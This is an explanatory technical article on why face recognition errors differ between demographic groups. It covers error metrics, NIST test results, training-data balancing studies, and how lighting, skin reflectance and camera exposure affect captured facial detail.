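# How lighting and image capture cause accuracy gaps between groups in face recognition

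## How face recognition works and how its errors are compared between groups

Face recognition software compares faces in images to establish whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search millions of stored photographs for a suspect. The best current algorithms are very accurate. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes a test in which a 2004 portrait of the speaker was stored in a database with images of 12 million other people. Searches using photographs of the speaker taken in shadow or in full profile still returned the portrait as the top match.

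The remaining errors occur at different rates for people of different sex, age and ancestry. Such a difference is called an accuracy gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests, calls it a demographic differential. Part of the gap comes from the light on a face and the way a camera records it, before any recognition software runs. Another part appears even in excellent photographs. Separating the two requires some knowledge of the steps in a recognition system and the errors it can make.

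### From photograph to decision

A camera first captures a photograph of the person, called the probe image. The system already holds a reference image, such as a passport portrait. A face detector locates the face in the probe. Alignment software then rotates and scales the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth are at standard positions, and crops out most of the rest. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding, or template. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people.

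ArcFace, an open-source recogniser common in research, takes an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels and returns an embedding of 512 numbers (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*). A colour crop of that size holds 37,632 values, so the embedding drops nearly everything in the picture. Ideally it drops the lighting, background and expression and keeps what distinguishes one face from another, but it cannot keep detail that the camera never recorded.

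ArcFace compares two embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity. If one pictures each embedding as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + a₅₁₂². The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With two numbers in place of 512, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Because the formula divides by the lengths, the result depends only on direction, so doubling every number in one embedding does not change it.

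The result is the similarity score of the pair. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold its owner has chosen. Developers use different scales, so a score means little without its threshold. Nor is the score the probability that the two faces belong to one person. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2024 product from Idemia gave 6803.72 and a 2025 product from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on either product. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave 2521, a score that 48% of such pairs would reach, so it failed to match the photographs.

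Systems use these comparisons in two ways. One-to-one verification compares the probe with a single reference, as when a traveller presents a passport. One-to-many search looks for the person in the probe in a database, or gallery, usually by comparing the probe with every entry. Some searches return only candidates who score at or above a threshold. Police searches have traditionally returned a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, a human reviewer has to notice that none of the faces on such a list is a match.

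### Counting the errors

A mated (or genuine) pair is two images of the same person, and a non-mated (or impostor) pair is two images of different people. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that are missed because they score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

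The false match rate (FMR) depends heavily on which strangers the tester pairs up. For men aged 20 to 35, Grother showed that one algorithm's FMR was about 1 in 1,550 when both men came from Ghana, and about one in a million, the bottom of the chart's scale, when one came from Ghana and the other from Poland. Random pairings would therefore make any system look better than it is. For this reason, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) calls for pairing strangers of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

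Both rates count only comparisons that took place. A failure to acquire happens earlier, when the system gets no usable face image of a person in front of it. Suppose 1,000 enrolled people walk up to a gate, the camera gets no usable image of 30 of them, and the recogniser fails to match 10 of the other 970. The FNMR is about 1%, but the gate has turned away 4% of the people. A test that starts from stored photographs, as NIST's do, cannot detect a gap caused by failures to acquire.

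D-prime (d′) is another measure, and it does not depend on a threshold. It is the distance between the average mated score and the average non-mated score, divided by the spread of the scores. When both distributions have the same standard deviation, the spread is that standard deviation. The invented example below has three groups, bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one threshold of 0.40 for everybody.

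| Group | Average non-mated score | Average mated score | d′ | False matches per 100,000 non-mated pairs | Missed matches per 100,000 mated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 6 | 135 | 135 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.75 | 6 | 621 | 23 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.65 | 5 | 621 | 621 |

The recogniser distinguishes images of the same person from images of different people equally well in groups A and B. But all of B's scores are 0.05 higher, and this shift alone gives B more than four times as many false matches as A and about a sixth as many missed matches. Setting a threshold of 0.45 for group B alone would make the two groups' error rates equal. However, NIST notes that deployed systems usually have one fixed threshold because they cannot adjust it according to who is in the picture.

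Group C's problem is worse because its two distributions lie closer together, so the recogniser is less able to tell the group's members apart. Moving C's threshold to 0.45 would reduce false matches to 135 per 100,000 but raise missed matches to 2,275. No threshold makes the recogniser as accurate for group C as it is for group A.

Real data contain both patterns. Pangelinan and colleagues report that earlier comparisons of African American and Caucasian faces found a higher FMR for African Americans and a higher FNMR for Caucasians at a fixed threshold, which resembles B against A. Women compared with men are more like C. In ArcFace's results for Caucasian, African American and Asian faces, women had higher non-mated scores, lower mated scores and a smaller d′ than men. A study that reports only d′ would miss a gap of the first type.

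### Who bears the cost

A missed match in a cooperative setting inconveniences the person at the camera. A phone stays locked, or an airline passenger has to queue for a paper check. This may be a small nuisance once, but a considerable one if it happens to the same people every week. In other settings, the person benefits from the error. For example, someone refused a visa may apply again under a new name, and if the search misses the earlier application, the error harms the country that issues the visa.

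In one-to-one verification, a false match lets an intruder in, so a group with a high FMR has weaker protection against impostors who resemble its members. When Apple launched Face ID in 2017, it said the chance that a random person could unlock a given phone was about 1 in 1,000,000. According to Pangelinan and colleagues, some Chinese users then reported that their phones opened for other people.

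In one-to-many search, a false match can implicate someone who was not at the scene. Grother cites Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom police in Michigan and New Jersey wrongly arrested after face searches. False matches also occur in shops. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system had generated thousands of false-positive matches, and it barred the company from using facial surveillance for five years.

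Search also multiplies small rates. NIST works through a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and no false matches between the sexes. Now search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery. Each woman's photograph meets 20,000 chances of a false match, so about 200 of the women's searches return a wrong person, against about 8 of the men's. Women are a minority of the gallery and still suffer nearly all the errors. (The simple multiplication overstates the women's figure a little; the exact one is nearer 180. It also fails for algorithms that do not search by making every comparison separately.)

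Whether a gap in missed matches or in false matches matters more depends on who walks past the camera. At a boarding gate, almost everyone is a legitimate passenger, so most errors are missed matches. At a stadium with a watchlist, almost nobody is on the list, so almost all of the tens of thousands of people scanned each day can only be cleared or wrongly flagged. A gap in false matches there means that bystanders from some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others.

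### How large the gaps are now

The best-known error rates in this area come from gender classification, a different task from face recognition. In *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that assigns a gender label to a face. For one product, they reported an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Gender classification labels a single image and does not compare pairs, so it has no false match rate or false non-match rate, and those percentages cannot be used as a substitute for either. Pangelinan and colleagues note that press coverage generally conflated the two tasks.

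NIST published its first large study of how face recognition errors differ between groups in 2019. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs from US government databases. In one-to-one matching, false positives were more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for Caucasian ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100 depending on the algorithm. Missed matches varied far less between groups. NIST later described the differences in missed-match rates as small when the people photographed were cooperative, and the differences in false-positive rates as massive even in those images.

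Gaps of that order persist in NIST's newer material. Its leaderboard guide, last updated in December 2025, gives results for one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics at a single threshold, chosen for a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. The actual FMR was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women was some 220 times the rate for the Polish men. Age and sex account for much of that difference, since the rate for Polish women over 65 was roughly 1 in 1,700. Among women over 65, the Nigerian rate was still about 24 times the Polish rate.

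One-to-many results differ just as widely between algorithms. NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group's false alarm rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The larger ratio is partly due to the gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so created more chances of error. The gallery's make-up cannot explain the difference between the two algorithms, because both searched the same gallery.

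The ratios are much closer to one for missed matches than for false matches. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports both ratios for a July 2022 algorithm from Corsight AI, comparing the error rate of the worst-served group with the geometric mean of all groups. The ratio was 1.01 for missed matches (FNMR) and 20.63 for false matches (FMR).

These ratios should be compared with caution because they come from different tests. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which has the one-to-one tables (last updated in March 2025), the FMR figures come from high-quality frontal portraits and cover 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age bands and two sexes. The FNMR figures compare airport entry photographs with portraits, use a stricter threshold and divide people by region of birth only. The more finely a tester divides people, the more extreme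 the worst group is likely to look. The finer division of the FMR figures therefore inflates the contrast somewhat, though hardly enough to produce a difference between 1% and twentyfold. The choice of summary measure also matters. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single fairness metric reliably assesses demographic bias.

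The leading algorithms changed order in NIST's September 2026 one-to-one results, but the gaps between groups remained (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). NIST closely links missed matches to photo quality, but better photographs cannot be the whole remedy, because the widest gaps in its one-to-one tables are in false matches and come from portraits that are already good.

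## Why equal numbers of faces do not give equal accuracy

A common explanation for accuracy gaps is that developers train recognisers on too few faces of some groups. Most training photographs come from the web, and the resulting collections are unbalanced. MS1MV3, a widely used set of about 5 million images, is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian (Kolla and Savadamuthu, 2022, *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*).

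During training, a network adjusts its embeddings until it can tell apart the people in its training set. If very few of them are Black women, learning the features that distinguish one Black woman from another does little to reduce its training errors, so the network may never learn them. If it doesn't, it will produce similar embeddings for different Black women, which raises their non-mated scores and leads to false matches.

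Experiments confirm that recognition accuracy for a group usually improves when the training data contain more of its members. However, they have not shown that collecting equal numbers of faces from every group, the simple remedy suggested by this sampling account, produces equal accuracy.

### Training by group in 2012

In a 2006 NIST test, before today's neural networks, algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces, and Western algorithms did better on White faces. Klare, Burge and colleagues tested the effect of training directly in *Face Recognition Performance* (2012). They drew on 102,942 mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office, two per person, and trained a recogniser called 4SF on one group at a time and on equal mixtures. Most groups had about 8,000 people for training and another 8,000 for testing.

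Training 4SF only on the group being tested reduced errors for Black people but not for women. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it missed 24.6% of Black mated pairs after training on White faces alone and 19.8% after training on Black faces alone. Even the version trained only on Black faces missed slightly fewer White pairs (19.0%) than Black ones. With an equal mixture of groups, 4SF missed 21.6% of Black pairs and 17.0% of White pairs. After training on both sexes equally, it missed 27.0% of women's pairs and 13.8% of men's. After training on women alone, it missed 28.5% of women's pairs.

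Klare and colleagues also tested two methods that describe the texture of a face with fixed formulas. These methods involve no training, so imbalanced training data cannot affect them. Both did worse on women than on men, and worse on Black faces than on White ones. One missed 45.6% of women's pairs and 26.0% of men's.

The lower accuracy for women and Black people could come from the faces or from the photographs, because even an untrained method works from what the camera recorded. The data therefore do not establish the researchers' conclusion that these groups are inherently harder to recognise. The researchers also fixed the false match rate within each group, which in effect gave each group its own threshold. A group with high non-mated scores therefore had a stricter threshold, and more missed matches, than it would in a system with one threshold for everybody.

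### Balancing the training data by sex

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, ran a similar experiment with a modern neural network. They trained it 42 times, using two photo collections, seven mixes of men and women, and three loss functions (the formulas used to score a network's mistakes during training). Five of the mixes ranged from all women to all men, and each of these had the same number of people and the same number of images.

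The researchers then tested the networks on four sets of photographs. After training on equal numbers of men and women, the networks recognised men more accurately in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie, in which the network matched almost nobody of either sex in a set of varied web photographs.

The table gives the percentage of mated pairs missed for the best combination of collection and loss function. The test photographs are mugshots, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000.

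| Women's share of training data | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.09 | 2.29 | 5.21 | 1.65 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 2.55 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 3.49 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 5.06 | 0.19 | 2.12 |

Representation in the training data matters. Caucasian women had twice as many missed matches when the training data contained no women as when half were women. Yet even with equal numbers of women and men, Caucasian women's rate of missed matches was more than three times that of Caucasian men, and the ratio of women's rate to men's was larger among African Americans.

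For this combination, the gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data. (The paper's abstract states that a majority of male images minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion show the opposite.) Among Caucasians, the gap narrowed mainly because men's results got worse. Raising the share of women from 50% to 75% nearly doubled men's missed matches and barely reduced women's.

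A companion paper, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), reports that women's mated and non-mated scores remained closer together than men's after training on either of two sex-balanced collections. Pangelinan and colleagues reviewed this work and found no empirical evidence that gender-balanced training equalises accuracy.

### Balancing the training data by race

Most experiments on race use BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs with 7,000 people under each of four labels: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The usual test is Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has an equal number of pairs for each label. Researchers generally report accuracy, the share of pairs that the recogniser classifies correctly, and often choose the best threshold for each group separately. The resulting accuracies can be similar even when the groups'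 false match rates differ greatly at a shared threshold.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained networks on datasets with 89 different racial mixes. Each dataset had 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each person. When every group had an equal share, accuracy was 71.7% for African and Asian faces, 75.3% for Indian faces and 80.7% for Caucasian faces. Accuracy was also highest for Caucasian faces in all 45 of the mixes closest to equality. One of those mixes had twice as many African as Caucasian people, yet accuracy was still lower for African faces (74.5%) than for Caucasian faces (80.3%).

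Gwilliam and colleagues highlight a mix with 30% African faces and 23.3% of each other group. It had the same average accuracy as the equal mix, about 74.8%, but the variance between groups fell from 13.53 to 8.24. Much of this difference may be noise, since a very similar mix, with 28% African faces, had a variance of 12.16. The result therefore doesn't justify recommending 30% as a general rule.

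These were weak recognisers. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained stronger ones on the whole of BUPT-Balancedface, and separately on the much larger and mostly Caucasian MS1MV3:

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface (equal shares) | 94.85% | 94.37% | 96.97% | 95.48% |
| MS1MV3 (76.3% Caucasian) | 96.75% | 96.42% | 99.02% | 97.32% |

Training on the unbalanced set gave higher accuracy for every group, including Indian faces, which make up only 2.6% of it. The spread between groups was almost the same in percentage points, but balance did help in relative terms. The error rate for Asian faces was 1.9 times the Caucasian rate after balanced training and 3.7 times after unbalanced training.

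Leaving a group out altogether reduced accuracy on that group far more. When Kolla and Savadamuthu removed all African faces from the balanced set, accuracy on African faces fell from 94.85% to 83.05%. Removing Asian faces lowered accuracy on Asian faces from 94.37% to 85.60%.

In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes when a group is underrepresented in the training data but not absent. With 7,000 people per group, their network's accuracy ranged from 93.38% for African faces to 96.67% for Caucasian faces. When they randomly removed half of the Caucasian people, accuracy on Caucasian faces was still 95.60%, about two points above the figure for African faces, even though the training data now included twice as many people in the African group.

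The choice of people mattered as well as the number. Neto and colleagues used a classifier to score how clearly each person's photographs fitted their group label. Accuracy on African faces was 92.78% when they kept the 3,500 African people with the highest scores, and 89.95% when they kept the 3,500 with the lowest. Some of the low scorers probably had the wrong label, and others had features common to more than one group.

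The team also used the scores to halve the dataset without keeping the groups equal in size. The gap between the best and worst groups was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 after random removal that kept the groups equal. Average accuracy was the same in both cases, but all four groups did worse than with the full dataset.

In the most recent test, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) compared BUPT-Balancedface with BUPT-GlobalFace, a larger collection whose racial shares roughly follow the world's population. The study used one threshold for all groups and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors.

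On a test set called Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), the coefficient for false matches was 0.82 after unbalanced training and 0.44 after balanced training, a considerable improvement but still far from equality. The coefficient for missed matches was worse after balanced training, at 0.20 compared with 0.13. On RFW, the coefficient for false matches was 0.64 with either training set. That figure is less reliable because the same few values recur across the methods tested, which suggests that each is based on very few false matches. The two training sets also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

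Linghu and colleagues change the training method because they regard imbalanced data as only one cause of the accuracy gap.

### What a balanced test set should balance

Head counts matter even less in a test set. An error rate is a proportion, so testing more people makes it more precise but does not push it up or down. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, checked this for eight groups, defined by race and sex. They drew samples of 200 people with 15 images each, 100 with 20 and 50 with 25. The distributions of scores barely changed. (In one-to-many search, the size and make-up of the gallery do affect the errors.)

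The content of the photographs changes the scores. Wu and Bowyer examined BFW, BUPT-Balancedface and DemogPairs, three datasets with equal numbers of people from each group. Face brightness in these sets ranged from below 10 to above 220 on a scale of 0 to 255, and none of them controlled head pose or image quality.

The researchers therefore built a new test set, the BA-test, from a large web collection called VGGFace2. They kept faces within 20 degrees of frontal, with brightness between about 116 and 199 and image quality above a minimum. They also removed many photographs labelled with the wrong person's name. They did not try to equalise the number of people in each group, and the set has 3,631 White men and 188 Black women.

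The table shows each group's false match rate as a multiple of the rate for White men. Wu and Bowyer set the threshold in each dataset using images of White men, then applied it to everyone.

| Group | BFW (equal head counts) | Random sample of VGGFace2 | BA-test (controlled images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Black men | 16.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Black women | 35.7 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
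| Indian men | 32.3 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| Indian women | 33.4 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Asian men | 22.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Asian women | 53.3 | 26.7 | 16.0 |

The gaps are smallest in the BA-test, which Wu and Bowyer present as an advantage of their approach. But much of the improvement over BFW already appears in the random sample, which had no image controls, so comparing the last two columns better shows the effect of the controls. The controls made a large difference for Asian women and almost none for Black women, whose false match rate remained about 30 times that of White men.

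Rates of missed matches also remained unequal. On a harder selection from the BA-test, with 90 people per group, the best of five recognisers matched 98.8% of same-person image pairs for White men and 90.0% for Asian women.

### Three ways capture conditions create a gap

Equal head counts do nothing to ensure that people in different groups have photographs taken in equally good conditions, or that poor conditions affect everyone equally. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a recogniser misses 1% of mated pairs in good light and 10% in dim light, whoever is in the picture. If a fraction p of a group's pairs involve dim light, its overall rate is:

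FNMR = (1 − p) × 1% + p × 10%

This formula does not include the number of people in the group. The table applies the formula to two groups, A and B, and adds cases in which dim light reduces accuracy more for group B.

| Case | Dim share, A | Dim share, B | B's FNMR in dim light | Overall FNMR, A | Overall FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is more often in dim light | 10% | 40% | 10% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
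| Equal conditions, equal harm | 25% | 25% | 10% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| Equal conditions, more harm to B | 25% | 25% | 20% | 3.25% | 5.75% |
| B is more often in dim light and suffers more | 10% | 40% | 20% | 1.9% | 8.6% |

**Different conditions for different groups.** In the top row, the recogniser performs equally well on both groups in the same light, but B's error rate is more than twice A's because more of B's photographs are dim. Group membership and lighting go together, so an effect of light looks like an effect of race, which statisticians call confounding. This could happen if one airport had poor lighting and mostly served travellers from one region. Giving both groups the same mix of light removes the gap.

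**Greater harm from the same conditions.** Dark skin reflects less light to the camera, so a darker face can lose more detail in dim light. Statisticians call this kind of unequal effect an interaction. In the third row, both groups have the same share of dim photographs, but a gap of 2.5 percentage points remains. Since the conditions are already equal, equalising them cannot help. Eliminating dim light would help, because both groups have an FNMR of 1% in good light. A test done only in good light would therefore miss the problem.

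**Uneven conditions inside a balanced dataset.** People who assemble a dataset usually count faces but don't control the lighting and capture conditions of the photographs they find. A test set with 1,000 mated pairs from each group could contain 100 dim pairs from group A and 400 from group B, which would give false non-match rates of 1.9% and 4.6% despite the equal counts. The same imbalance in a training set would give the network 900 well-lit pairs from group A and only 600 from group B.

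Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame than African and Caucasian ones in the BUPT-Balancedface training set, whereas faces from all four groups took up a similar share of the frame in the RFW test photographs. This may explain why their ArcFace network was less accurate on Asian faces after training only on Asian faces (71.8%) than after training only on Caucasian ones (76.4%).

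Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face before training. As one would expect, accuracy on Asian faces was higher with Asian training data (89.2%) than with Caucasian training data (77.7%). Framing is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two teams' results, but it is unproven because their training procedures also differed in other ways.

Image quality also differs between groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu ran quality-scoring software on BUPT-Balancedface and found average scores ranging from 66.6 for Asian faces to 71.6 for African faces. The low score for Asian faces is consistent with the low accuracy on them. But African faces had the highest quality score and lower accuracy than Caucasian faces, so quality as measured here cannot explain that gap. Kolla and Savadamuthu also caution that the scoring software may be biased.

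### Mugshots and border photographs

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) offers a large comparison between well-controlled and poorly controlled photographs. It used mugshots, visa photographs and portraits from applications for immigration benefits, which largely complied with image-capture standards, and photographs of travellers entering the United States, which often did not because border officers had little time and little control over the surroundings.

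The groups with the most missed matches differed by type of photograph. In mugshots, the rates of missed matches were highest for Asian and American Indian people and lowest for Black people. In border photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.

Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality. In the late 1990s, the FBI asked NIST to develop guidance for taking mugshots, and that work explicitly considered how to photograph both dark and light skin. When the researchers compared application portraits with each other, missed matches were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure.

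This comparison supports the view that poor capture causes part of the gap in missed matches, but it is not a controlled experiment. The mugshots were labelled by race and the border photographs by country of birth, so the groups in the two sets consist of different people. Some groups may also have had longer intervals between their mugshots, and ageing increases missed matches. The study did not relate errors to skin tone or try to establish what caused the errors.

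NIST's low rate of missed matches for Black people in mugshots seems to contradict Klare and colleagues, who found more missed matches for Black people than for White people. The thresholds may explain some of the difference, because NIST used one threshold for everybody and Klare and colleagues in effect raised it for groups with high scores. The algorithms were also several years apart.

The gaps in false matches, however, remained wide even in the high-quality application portraits. People from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false matches, and people from Eastern Europe had the fewest. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

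Several algorithms developed in China were an exception, which suggests that training data affect these false matches. They had low false match rates for East Asian faces, in some cases lower than for Caucasian faces. NIST did not train the algorithms and used the developer's location as a proxy for the faces in the training data. But it tested every algorithm on the same photographs, so capture conditions alone cannot explain why the groups ranked differently between algorithms.

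## How light, skin and camera settings determine what a face image contains

Three things set the brightness of skin in a photograph: the light falling on the face, the fraction of it that the skin reflects, and the exposure, which is the amount of light the camera records. To a first approximation they multiply:

recorded signal = illumination × skin reflectance × exposure

Halving the lamp's output therefore has the same effect on the signal as halving the skin's reflectance. Both reductions apply to dark skin in dim light. The formula also means nobody can work out a person's skin tone from a photograph without knowing something about the lamp and the camera.

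### Light on the skin

Some of the light that hits a face bounces straight off the oily surface of the skin, as it would off a window. *Human Skin Models in Biophotonics* puts this specular reflection at 4–7% of the incoming light. For light that arrives head-on, the share is (n − 1)² / (n + 1)², where n is the refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light. Skin oil has an n of about 1.5, which gives 4%. Pigment does not appear in the formula, so specular reflection is similar on dark and light skin. The reflected light has the colour of the lamp and forms bright highlights on the forehead, nose and cheeks.

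The rest of the light enters the skin. *Decomposing multispectral face images into diffuse and specular shading and biophysical parameters* (2019) describes its path. The light first crosses the epidermis, the outer layer, where the pigment melanin absorbs some of it. In the dermis below, blood absorbs some of the green and blue. Much of the remaining light returns through the epidermis, where melanin again absorbs some of it. The light that emerges, called diffuse reflection, spreads in all directions and carries the colour of the skin itself, including moles and other marks.

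Because light crosses the epidermis twice, pigment strongly affects how much of it returns. According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, melanin granules fill between 1% and 43% of the epidermis, and the absorption coefficient μ for red light is 0.72 per millimetre in fair skin and 8.24 in dark skin. With an epidermis 0.1 mm thick and no scattering, the fraction of light that survives both crossings is e^(−2 × 0.1 × μ), which is 87% for fair skin and 19% for dark skin. Melanin absorbs blue light even more strongly.

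Surface reflection is about the same for everyone, but dark skin has weaker diffuse reflection, so glare makes up a larger share of the light from it. A highlight can hide the detail beneath it. In their presentation *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) advise engineers to optimise cameras for diffuse reflection.

The lamp's position also affects how much light reaches each part of the face. A cheek turned 60 degrees away from the light receives half as much as one facing it directly. Ceiling lamps leave the eye sockets in shadow, and a window to one side leaves half the face dark. The camera has to record these shadows as well as the differences between people's skin.

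### A worked example with the darkest and lightest faces

Researchers usually describe skin colour with three numbers on the CIELAB scale. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, while a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. Researchers measure L* by pressing a colormeter against the skin. The colormeter has its own lamps, so the light in the room doesn't affect the reading.

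Vemury and Sirotin report facial readings from more than 1,000 volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that tests face recognition systems for the US Department of Homeland Security. Skin lightness ranged from 23 to 66. A standard formula converts L* to reflectance, Y:

Y = ((L* + 16) / 116)³

The darkest face reflected about 3.8% of the light and the lightest about 35%, a ratio of 9.3. Photographers call each doubling of light a stop, so the two faces are 3.2 stops apart.

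Suppose a camera photographs both people in the same light and with the same settings. Each pixel on its sensor converts light into electrons, up to a maximum. A pixel that reaches the maximum is saturated and records plain white. If the lighter face fills the pixels to 80% of the maximum, the darker one fills them to 80 / 9.3 = 8.6%.

The weaker signal is also noisier relative to its size. Photons arrive at random moments, so the number of electrons a pixel collects varies between photographs, by about √N around an average of N. This variation, called shot noise, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of N / √N = √N. In a pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons, the lighter face produces 8,000, for a ratio of 89, while the darker face produces about 860, for a ratio of 29, or about a third as high. The sensor's electronics add a roughly fixed amount of noise, which degrades the smaller signal more.

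Finally, the camera stores each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. Before doing so it applies a tone curve, which gives dark areas a larger share of the levels. The usual curve is sRGB. For a signal x between 0 and 1, and leaving aside the very darkest values, the stored value is:

V = 255 × (1.055 × x^(1/2.4) − 0.055)

The lighter face comes out at level 231 and the darker one at 83. Without the curve, the darker face would be at 22. Even with the curve, fine detail covers fewer levels on the darker face. A wrinkle that reflects 10% less light than the surrounding skin differs from it by about 10 levels on the lighter face and 4 on the darker one. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) likewise notes that wrinkles and moles are typically less visible in images of very dark skin.

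The example treats both faces as flat, grey and free of highlights, and ignores the noise reduction, local brightening and compression that cameras apply. It also compares the two extremes of a sample. In *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report an average L* of 39.6 for African participants and 61.2 for Caucasian ones. Those averages correspond to reflectances of about 11% and 29%, a difference of 1.4 stops. If the lighter face again had a pixel value of 231, the darker face would have a value of 149 and a signal-to-noise ratio 1.6 times lower.

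That comparison may understate the difference worldwide, because the African readings came from people measured in Leeds. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)* that the collection includes no Africans living in Africa.

Cameras can still capture dark skin well. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light levels that a camera can record with detail, and good sensors have a range of well over 1,000 to 1. Both faces in the example fit easily within that. A face loses serious detail only when there is another problem, such as dim light or the wrong exposure.

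### How automatic exposure goes wrong

Most cameras set the exposure automatically. *Personalized Exposure Control Using Adaptive Metering and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that manufacturers rarely publish full details of how this works. Traditionally, the camera measures the average brightness of the scene and adjusts the exposure until that average matches a mid-grey surface, which reflects 18% of the light.

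The rule fails when the background is much brighter or darker than mid-grey. Suppose a face fills a quarter of the frame and a white wall that reflects 80% of the light fills the rest. With the lighter face from the example, the average reflectance is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 35% = 69%. To bring that down to 18%, the camera cuts the exposure to about a quarter, and the face drops to 9.2% of the maximum signal. The darker face, photographed alone against the same wall, drops to 1.1%. The table gives the stored face brightness for this case and two others.

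| What the camera measures | Lighter face | Darker face |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, white wall behind | 86 | 27 |
| Whole frame, black curtain behind (reflects 3%) | 199 | 127 |
| Face only | 118 | 118 |

Against the white wall, the wrinkle on the darker face differs from its surroundings by fewer than two levels, so noise can easily hide it. A bright window has the same effect, but it can be much stronger.

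If the camera sets exposure from the face alone, both people's faces come out equally bright in separate photos. Some phones give priority to faces, but the software has to find the face first, which is harder when the face is underexposed. The darker face also needs 9.3 times as much exposure as the lighter one. The camera can keep its shutter open longer, which blurs movement, or open its lens wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus. It can also amplify the signal, but this brightens the noise too. When the two people stand side by side in one photo, no single exposure gives both faces the same brightness.

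Too much light also erases detail, starting in the brightest areas. If the camera doubled the exposure in the worked example, the lighter face would need 160% of the maximum signal. Its pixels would all saturate at 255, so the wrinkle would have the same value as the skin around it, and no later processing could recover the difference. The darker face would rise to 115, well within range. A flash can easily overexpose a face at close range, because halving the distance to a small lamp quadruples the light on the face.

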